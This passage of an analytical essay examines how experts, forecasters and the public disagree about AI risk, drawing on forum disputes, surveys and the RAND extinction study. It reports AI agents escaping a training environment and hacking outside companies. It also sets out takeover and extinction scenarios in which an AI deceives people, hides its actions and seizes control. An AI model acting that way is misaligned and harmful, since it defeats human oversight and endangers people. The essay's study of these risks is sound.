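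Loosemore answered by naming psychologists with whom he had discussed these questions or whose work he thought supported him. Yudkowsky looked up two of them, found no papers on heuristics and biases, the field that studies such errors, and concluded that Loosemore didn't know the field existed. That conclusion was hasty, because Loosemore had also named Barbara Mellers, who had published experiments with Kahneman on this kind of error. Her name on the list doesn't show that she agreed with Loosemore, and he admitted that his understanding of some of these authors was limited.

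The next day Loosemore began reposting his old messages to the list in a series of at least nine parts (*Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*). Yudkowsky banned him, and they have never agreed about why. Loosemore said in 2012 that Yudkowsky had denounced him, thrown him off the list and forbidden others to discuss him, all for suggesting that an outside expert settle the argument. Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's director, attributed the ban to dishonesty in Loosemore's messages, which Loosemore denied. In the August message Yudkowsky accused Loosemore of ignorance but expressly declined to say that Loosemore was bluffing, so the charge of dishonesty has to rest on other messages.

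Other accounts don't completely favour either man. A list member who had seen many of the emails said that Loosemore disagreed often and undiplomatically, but was obviously not the stupid troll Yudkowsky took him for. Traffic on SL4 fell for months afterwards, and many members moved to a new list that Goertzel set up. The fairest verdict seems to be that of a LessWrong reader who went through the exchange in 2012 and thought that Loosemore had lost the argument, but that Yudkowsky should never have used his power to ban someone in a dispute he was part of.

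The same reader called the request for an outside adjudicator obnoxious, and another agreed, saying that facts and logic should be enough. But the dispute between the two men was about what published research had found, and a psychologist in that field could have told them quickly. Yudkowsky had himself appealed to experts, insisting that the ideas were not his own but "the mainstream conclusions of an experimental science".

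SL4 lost a trained critic of the Institute's theory of AI because of an argument about bank tellers. When Loosemore returned to the subject on LessWrong, one member wished he would write up his technical criticism under a pseudonym, without mentioning his credentials or the old quarrel. This would have been an informal version of the blind review that Medina had recommended for Yudkowsky's papers.

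Loosemore later complained that LessWrong voters had downvoted his comments until they were hidden. In those comments, he had argued that Yudkowsky misunderstood a thought experiment about consciousness by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers then joined the discussion and, according to Loosemore, said the same thing, but nobody hid his comments. Muehlhauser replied that readers had found Chalmers's comments valuable even where they disagreed, and that he himself had strongly contradicted Yudkowsky on the site and received plenty of upvotes for it. Disagreement alone was therefore not enough to get a comment hidden, but it is unclear whether voters were responding to how well Chalmers argued or to who he was.

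### The people who stayed away

Reputation also filtered people out, without anyone banning them. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a graduate student in pure mathematics wrote that he kept meeting clever people who he wished would take threats to human survival seriously. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky didn't find him credible, and the student thought this had made them less interested in the subject than if they had never heard of him.

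The student's main example was a remark by Yudkowsky about who would succeed him. Yudkowsky had said that if a meteorite killed him, Michael Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague named Marcello Herreshoff would have the task of recognising another Yudkowsky if one showed up. The student objected that outsiders couldn't check the implied claim, though he didn't say it was false, and that people are quick to distrust anyone who seems to be claiming more status than he has earned. He advised donors to withhold their money until the Institute required its staff to be more careful.

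He had raised this with Vassar, who was running the Institute at the time. He understood Vassar to say that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth having. He admitted that he might have misunderstood, and asked Vassar to clarify in public. If he had understood correctly, the Institute was treating its bad reputation as another test for supporters, and no loss of support could count against it because everyone who left would have failed the test.

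The first person to reply said that he ought to have been easy to win over. He had read much of the site, he distrusted academic respectability, and Yudkowsky and others had convinced him that the risks deserved more attention. But he kept seeing warning signs. The worst was that Yudkowsky had recently deleted a post by a member called Roko about how a future AI might punish people who had failed to help create it, and had called Roko an idiot in capital letters. Roko then left. The commenter thought a newcomer who read about this would be irrational not to suspect a cult. Another member was encouraged that as soon as one person in the thread criticised the site, others joined in.

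The student's evidence came from his own acquaintances, and in 2014 he added a note saying that his picture of the Institute had been somewhat unrepresentative and that his criticisms no longer applied. Kaufman's researcher still fits the student's theory closely, having extended a dislike of one man to an entire movement. The student also reported that Carl Shulman thought the Institute had put some people off but had done the cause more good than harm overall, though nobody had counted the people it put off or the people it won over.

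### What agreement is worth after the critics have gone

LessWrong's moderators still face the problem that Yudkowsky described in 2009. In August 2025 Oliver Habryka, the site's head administrator, announced in *Banning Said Achmiz* that he was banning Achmiz, a persistent critic, for three years. Habryka had spent around a hundred hours almost every year since about 2018 trying to turn Achmiz into a good commenter "by my lights". Achmiz objected to the idea that he had failed to learn something, and said that he and the moderators simply disagreed about how a forum should work.

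The long essay *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026) defends Achmiz as the person to have nearby when you fear you are fooling yourself: "If I can't explain it to Said Achmiz, I probably don't understand it." Such a critic is useful in a community whose members worry about groupthink. But when a critic also drives people out, a moderator loses somebody's judgement whether he bans the critic or keeps him. One participant in the dispute recalled that Benquo, another valued writer, had left after a series of fights in which Achmiz had probably played some part, and said that if the site could keep only one of them, he would keep Benquo.

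Departures can change what a forum's consensus means even if nobody behaves badly. Imagine that 100 capable people do all the reading and 30 of them are persuaded. If everyone stays, a visitor finds 30% agreement. If nine in ten of the unpersuaded leave, 37 people remain and 81% of them agree, though the arguments are no better. From the rate of agreement alone, the visitor can't tell this forum from one where 81 of the 100 were persuaded and nobody left.

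Specialists in any field tend to think their subject matters, since people seldom devote their careers to one they think is empty. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, argue that this matters more in AI safety. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and concluded that recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Members then take the resulting ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so an official who hears the same warning from all three may be hearing from one community. The paper explains how agreement could spread further than the evidence justifies, but it doesn't measure whether members judge AI any worse than other people do.

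In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) raise a related worry that treating AI safety as a matter of existential risk may exclude researchers who approach it from other directions. Their review of mostly peer-reviewed papers found a large body of practical work on the safety of current systems. Researchers could do this work without accepting anything on Yudkowsky's reading list.

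An outsider would learn most from people who did that reading, understood it, and left unconvinced. Hanson explained his reasons in writing at length, but most people who leave a forum just stop posting.

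## Whether skill in building AI carries over to judging its risks

The people who build AI are the obvious ones to ask whether it is dangerous, even though most of them never joined LessWrong or worked through its reading list. They know what the systems can do, how they learn and how often they fail, whereas someone who has never trained a neural network may be worrying about a machine that nobody knows how to build.

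Safety researchers reply that building AI and studying its dangers are different jobs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes one of them, Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that most AI researchers specialise in a single branch, such as computer vision, and that a software developer is not necessarily an expert on computer security. Field also cites Steinhardt's account of two ways of thinking about AI. Engineers start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. People with a more philosophical approach start from a very advanced system and ask what it would do, even if the thought experiment is implausible for present machines. It isn't obvious that experience training networks makes anyone good at the philosophical approach.

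Other people would rather ask specialists in other fields than either group. An AI can kill people only by some means, such as a weapon, a disease or an attack on the computers that run a power grid, and each of these has experts who have spent their careers studying it.

AI builders can't settle how risky AI is by authority, because the most eminent of them disagree. Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Bengio. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Hinton puts the chance of doom at 10–20%, while LeCun thinks it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Both call such numbers wild guesses. Both also know how to build neural networks about as well as anyone alive, so something other than technical skill must explain their disagreement.

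### A survey of 111 AI experts

Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Most recipients had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Field also included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the study. To qualify, a person needed a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role or one peer-reviewed paper. That is a low requirement for an expert, though the median academic had about five years' experience.

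About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), which Field had drawn from objections that AI experts raised in 42 earlier interviews. In the survey, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the average ratings for six of the statements, slightly shortened:

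| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
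| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that answers formed two clusters of belief. In the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can always switch them off and that the risks are overstated. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people who thought advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control also tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

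Many respondents don't fit neatly into either cluster of opinions. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve some concern.

Respondents' technical beliefs also correlated with what they wanted. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who thought nobody should ever build AGI rated it 1.8. This could be because people oppose AGI when they doubt that an off switch would work. But some respondents may have based their answer to the technical question on a general liking or dislike of AI.

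### Knowing the term and knowing the idea

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain concepts, including *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue some of the same subgoals whatever their main goal is. An AI with almost any aim has a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both would help it succeed. For example, Minsky's imaginary AI killed humanity only to get more computing hardware.

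Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had ever heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that at least 37% had. The 21% are those who said they knew the term well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Field reports the two answers in the 63% together, so the true figure is higher than 37% by however many of that group had heard of the term.

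Familiarity with the other safety terms varied. The share of respondents who knew a term well or fairly well was 47% for the *alignment problem* (the challenge of making AI reliably pursue human values and interests), 23% for *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), and 8% for *coherent extrapolated volition* (Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed).

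Field calls this a striking gap in knowledge. But 41% of the same experts had little or no familiarity with Markov random fields, a standard but specialised topic in machine learning, and nobody would call them unqualified to discuss machine learning for that reason. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Academics agreed almost as strongly as safety researchers that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, though 70% of the academics had at most heard of instrumental convergence. The two groups disagreed much more about whether people could still turn such an AI off.

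### Whether reading about the danger causes concern

In Field's survey, respondents who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to think the risks overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Some other gaps look larger. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it.

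That may be true, but people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and some of the most worried become safety researchers and learn the vocabulary on the job. Knowing the vocabulary would then correlate with being worried even if the reading had never changed anyone's mind.

A few safety researchers could strongly affect the result. Their averages in the table are all exact sevenths, so they probably come from seven people. Suppose those seven rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence at about 3.5 on Field's scale from 0 to 4. Their opinions are so far from everyone else's that they alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other respondents. Recalculating the correlation without them would show whether this happened.

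The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts. A sceptic could use the same kind of reasoning to suggest that people worry because they don't know how the systems work, but neither inference is safe.

Field did run a small experiment relevant to causation. The survey software randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell about the difficulty of giving AI the right aims, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about the dangers of new technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article on AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents then rated the nine statements again.

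Their concern rose a little, but too little to distinguish from chance. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, one would expect the warnings to have raised concern more. But the test was weak and could easily have missed a moderate effect, because the texts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people, about 22 per text, continued past them.

Some readers clearly understood what they read and still rejected it. One objected that trends don't continue forever, because if they did, Moore's Law would eventually give us transistors smaller than the smallest physically meaningful length. That objection isn't a sign of ignorance, though more reading on AI safety might change the person's mind.

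### Hinton and the radiologists

A large minority of Field's respondents thought the risks overstated. Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer, thinks so too, and he objects to the authority people grant to AI experts who warn of them. In *Fool's Expertise* (2026), a post on his blog The Observation Deck, he discusses an interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, how he could disagree with pioneers like Hinton. Huang replied that Hinton had been wrong before. Cantrill thinks Huang should have explained that Hinton was wrong because he makes claims far beyond his expertise.

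Cantrill uses radiology as his example. By his account, Hinton predicted in 2016 that radiology would cease to exist by 2021, and said nobody should train any more radiologists. The profession still exists. Radiologists do much more than interpret images, and Cantrill argues that Hinton would have learned this if he had asked one.

Hinton's best-known remark on the subject was a bit narrower than that. He said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten, and that people should stop training radiologists now. The first part is mostly about how well a network can read a scan, which is close to Hinton's field. The advice about training depends on what else radiologists do and what hospitals need, and he had no special knowledge of either. The example therefore fits Cantrill's argument well, but it is a single forecast that critics remember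 because it failed, so it can't show how often AI builders go wrong outside their field.

Cantrill's rule also applies to people who offer reassurance. Huang knows about chips and Cantrill knows about computer systems, but neither is an expert on viruses or nuclear war. Cantrill does, however, refer his readers to people who are. He argues that a catastrophe needs a long chain of causes across several fields, and that understanding one cause doesn't mean understanding the whole chain. He notes that the US National Transportation Safety Board sends a team with many specialities to investigate an accident.

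The comparison to a plane crash investigation is a good one, but it supports a mixed team. Investigators would include people who understand the engines even if those people had made bad predictions about airports.

### Security experts and the escaped agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from a training environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic then reported that its own agents had hacked into outside organisations. Cantrill said any security expert would point out that the OpenAI escape depended on a pedestrian failure of containment.

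Franziska Roesner, a computer security researcher at the University of Washington, said much the same in UW News' *Q&A* (2026). She found the hacks somewhat alarming because companies were building complex connected systems with little of the standard safeguarding and auditing. She said the results were "unsurprising to security experts", but people were sensationalising them as AI risk. Her colleague Noah Smith, who works on AI, said we have heard that the agents escaped but don't know enough about how they were contained. He added that Anthropic's later analysis showed the agents' behaviour depended heavily on their tools and access.

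An expert on neural networks might well have missed this, so it was worth asking Roesner. But weak security explains only why the agents could get out, not why they did or what they will be able to do when security improves. Smith acknowledged that the hacks may have established an important new capability. Aylin Caliskan, another AI researcher at the university, thought we should expect unforeseen exploits by default when such systems can interact with other complex systems.

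Knowledge of current attacks also goes out of date quickly. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants at a January event broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative". They meant criminals and governments, not AI companies' own agents, and they expected changes, so the summer's events did not prove them wrong. But anyone who took their description of the present as a forecast would have been surprised by what happened in July.

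### A study of extinction without AI experts

Cantrill treats *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* as his model for assessing the danger. Three RAND researchers, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, published it in May 2025. They consulted 11 RAND experts: six on biotechnology, two on nuclear weapons, two on risk analysis and one on climate change. They deliberately consulted no AI experts because they wanted to avoid predicting how AI would develop. Instead, they asked what an AI would have to be able to do to kill everyone.

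Vermeer describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. A global catastrophe that left survivors didn't count as extinction. The team asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing us all, not whether it would try.

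The team first considered nuclear war. An AI might start one if a government gave it a part in launch decisions, if it deceived the people in charge, or if it broke into the systems. But the team concluded that some people would probably survive even if the AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

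The team found disease harder to dismiss. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of the people on Earth would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100% lethality, and that an AI could help spread them fast. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as saying that it could not determine whether extinction was likely by this route, but "cannot rule out the possibility".

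The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would leave nowhere habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat that could falsify their hypothesis, though they were unsure how an AI would play a key part in it.

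In all three cases, the AI would need to have extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping it while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it were dead. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. The study was not designed to support that judgement, which is about values and how likely such an AI is.

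Cantrill takes the study as a reason not to fear what he calls apocalyptic forecasts from the AI companies. The study is useful but less reassuring than he suggests. The researchers tried to disprove the hypothesis that AI is not conclusively an extinction threat, and they found one route that could kill everyone and another that they couldn't rule out. They also consulted only one climate expert, for the scenario that turned out to be the most dangerous. Cantrill gives their conclusions extra weight because of RAND's history, but RAND doesn't have a single view. Within three months, another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), recommended emergency plans for an AI that escapes human oversight.

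### What a more capable AI could do about the obstacles

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, answered RAND in a LessWrong post, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to three methods humans already know about. It also thought RAND had used the wrong threshold, because an AI that wanted power wouldn't need to kill everyone. Conquerors seldom do. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once in control, an AI could kill the remaining people by whatever means and at whatever pace it chose.

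The Dutch example leaves out the German army, which was already in the country. An AI would need something equivalent. Several readers of the post wanted a concrete example of a method that RAND had missed, and one thought the argument about control unfairly changed the question, since RAND had chosen to study extinction. The Observatory also accused RAND of trying to work out the thoughts of something far cleverer than its researchers. This accusation is a little unfair, because RAND had avoided the question of what an AI would want, while the Observatory's own scenario depends on the AI wanting power.

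Its main point survives these objections. An expert on epidemics knows what stops people from causing one today, but some of those obstacles exist only because machines can't yet do certain things. RAND's researchers thought an AI would need either human helpers or generally capable robots to spread a disease, and robots to reach the survivors. Another RAND paper, however, warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from embodying hostile AI. One reader of the Observatory's post thought drones were probably good enough already, and a virologist has no special knowledge of whether that is right.

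Some of these obstacles would hold up better than others against a more intelligent AI. The finding on nuclear weapons depends mainly on the number of warheads and the amount of ash, which intelligence doesn't change unless the AI can also build more bombs. The finding on disease depends largely on what an AI could get robots or people to do, so it needs revising whenever AI improves. RAND's requirement that the AI have extinction as an objective is even less reassuring, because if instrumental convergence is right, an AI could adopt that objective as a step towards another goal.

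### Dividing the claim among the experts

Vermeer's four requirements divide fairly clearly among three kinds of expert. Experts on weapons, disease and climate can say which steps a catastrophe would need and which of them are physically impossible. AI builders are better placed to say whether a system can carry out those steps now, and what it would take to build one that could. Safety researchers study whether such a system would acquire a dangerous objective and whether anyone would notice in time. They have thought about these questions longest, though none of them has been able to observe a superintelligent AI.

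Some AI companies already split the work in roughly this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praises one company for working out the steps to a biological or chemical weapon with outside specialists, including some from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The company can then try to stop its AI from helping with those steps. The review still gives it only half marks for its published risk models, partly because the company described a single pathway and there may be others.

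Dividing the claim by route also makes it easy to overlook how the routes combine. RAND's team noted that a disease would not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then hit the survivors. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) makes a similar point, that AI changes the speed and scale of existing risks and how they interact. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper from October 2026, adds that human use of AI, institutions' dependence on it and inadequate safeguards could turn a technical failure into a catastrophe. To judge these factors, one would want people who know how governments and companies behave under pressure, but neither Field nor RAND's team sought them out.

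Somebody must still combine all these judgements into one estimate, and none of the specialists has a method for doing it. The Lancet Commission on threats to health faced this problem in 2026. Its co-chair, Christopher Murray, directs an institute that measures the causes of death and disease around the world. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the commission had no historical record from which to model human extinction by AI, so it took its odds from a forecasting tournament held four years earlier.

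## How far apart experts, forecasters and the public are

The odds that the Lancet Commission borrowed dated from 2022, but a larger project has been collecting new ones since June 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and check predictions, regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI through a panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute put the panel together.

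### Who is on the panel

The institute wanted experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. It looked for computer scientists with widely cited or top-rated papers on AI, prominent economists, staff of leading AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people from policy. Twelve had appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI.

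The institute invited 67 superforecasters through Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of them, and 60 took part. Most had finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament.

The 1,400 members of the public were mostly people who had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier online studies. Few of them were Republicans over 50 or people with only a high-school education, so the institute recruited more of both. It then weighted the answers to match the US population on characteristics such as age, income and party.

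The institute pays experts about $167 per LEAP survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8, plus prizes for accuracy. On each of the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. Half an hour is a long time for an opinion survey, so even LEAP's public participants are unusually attentive.

### What each group expects

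Pew Research Center surveyed more people but asked for their opinions rather than forecasts. In 2024 it surveyed 5,410 US adults, recruited by random sampling of home addresses, and 1,013 experts in the United States, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The table compares some of them with results from LEAP's spring 2026 surveys, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

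| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | not asked | 17% | Pew, 2024 |
| Much the same question | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% | LEAP, April–May 2026 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | not asked | 64% | Pew, 2024 |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% | LEAP, April–May 2026 |
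| Chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% | LEAP, May–June 2026 |
| Year by which AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 | LEAP, April–May 2026 |

Members of the public on LEAP's panel expect AI to have less impact than the experts do, including less harm. The institute asks panellists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' latest average rating was 8.06, the superforecasters' 7.89 and the public's 7.25.

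The same pattern holds for benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (summer 2026), the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, but 500,000 if it is rapid. The public and the superforecasters also expected rapid progress to save lives, but thought it would make less difference.

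Experts and superforecasters mostly agree with each other. In late 2025, when they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected slightly more progress than the experts on some questions. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

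AI experts and superforecasters may be further apart on extinction. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about eight times the median superforecaster's estimate.

### Where the public is more worried, and where less

In Pew's survey, 51% of the public felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. More of the public was very or extremely concerned about job losses (56%, against 25% of the experts) and about people losing touch with each other (57% against 37%). But similar shares of both groups worried about bias, and slightly more of the experts worried about inaccurate information. Over half of each group feared that the government would regulate AI too little.

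The public was less likely than experts to expect job losses in some occupations. For example, 33% of the public expected AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts.

People can dislike AI more than experts do and still think it less likely to cause a disaster, because someone can expect AI to take her job and annoy her without expecting it to transform the world. In Pew's survey, 43% of the public expected AI to harm them personally and 24% expected it to benefit them, while 76% of the experts expected to benefit. The experts work on AI, so many of them are probably right about that, but their answers are little evidence of what AI will do for anyone else.

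LEAP's public was also much more positive than Pew's about AI's effect on the country (42% against 17%), while experts gave almost the same answer in both surveys. The gap between experts and the public is therefore 39 points in Pew's survey and about 16 in LEAP's. The more likely reason for the difference is that LEAP recruited people who enjoy long online forecasting studies, and weighting them by age and income doesn't make them typical in other ways. Opinion may also have changed in the 20 months between the surveys.

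### Disagreement inside the groups

Experts differ widely among themselves. Of Pew's experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The gap between men and women was even larger, with 63% of the male experts but only 36% of the female experts thinking AI would be good for the country. The overall figure of 56% is therefore close to the male view. In Field's survey, too, safety researchers were much more worried than other AI experts.

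Groups of experts differ much less in LEAP's forecasts than in Pew's survey. Murphy and colleagues found that the differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were small and rarely statistically significant. One likely reason is that LEAP mostly asks for measurable quantities, such as the share of electricity that AI will use, whereas Pew asked whom people trust and whether they think the effects will be good. Employers and personal experience have more influence on answers to questions like Pew's.

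Individual experts still disagreed a great deal. In 2025 a quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%. (OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems in September 2026.) Across all questions that let people express their uncertainty, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A policymaker who consults one economist and one computer scientist may hear two very different forecasts, but the difference probably has little to do with their professions.

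In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was for the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, a little faster than official forecasts. Disagreement was much larger within the groups than between them.

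Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, economists expected economic growth to rise to only 3.5% a year, though they thought the share of adults in work or looking for it would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Asking about each scenario separately showed that experts' long-run forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI would improve. Knowing how to build AI would help in predicting its progress, but it isn't clear that it helps much in predicting its economic effects.

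The groups forecast similar growth but differed on policy. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a government job guarantee. The general public supported all three. The public may care more about security, or may be more optimistic that such programmes work.

### What researchers and the public say about extinction

The most quoted figures on extinction come from AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. A total of 1,321 answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher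 figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

These answers are now three years old. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* used the 2023 answers to represent researchers' views. It also put the question to 241 language models, but these have probably learned from published polls, including the 2023 one, so their answers are not new expert opinions.

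*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The American public may hold similar views. In a *Politico* poll of 2,064 US adults in September 2026, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted it to continue, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

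In the same poll, 17% of respondents said advanced AI was "almost certain" to eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. This combined 63% isn't directly comparable to the researchers' 5%, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction could reasonably call that a moderate or even significant risk.

Near-certainty about doom must be considerably more common among the public in 2026, at 17%, than it was among researchers in 2023. If 17% of the researchers had given a probability of 95%, those answers alone would have accounted for almost all of the mean of 16.2%, and the other researchers would have had to answer close to zero. But half of the researchers gave 5% or more. Researchers may have become more worried since 2023, and the public poll took place after a summer of news about escaped AI agents.

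### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts asked researchers different versions of some questions in the same survey. Some were asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 2047. Others were asked about the full automation of labour, and their median answer was more than 69 years later, in the next century, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A job is a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job. Perhaps people who think about whole occupations remember everything a nurse or a plumber does, while people who think about "tasks" imagine something simpler.

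The answers about extinction had a similar problem. Researchers gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or disempowerment from AI in general. Those who got a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment because humans cannot control AI, gave a median of 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, just as someone can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

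The same researchers also gave different answers when the form of the question changed. AI Impacts asked them to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and 38% put at least 10% on extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. When it asked them directly for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, between 41.2% and 51.4% gave more than 10%, depending on the wording, according to a passage from the study in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. Unless some researchers don't regard disempowerment as extremely bad, a good number of them changed their estimate within a single survey.

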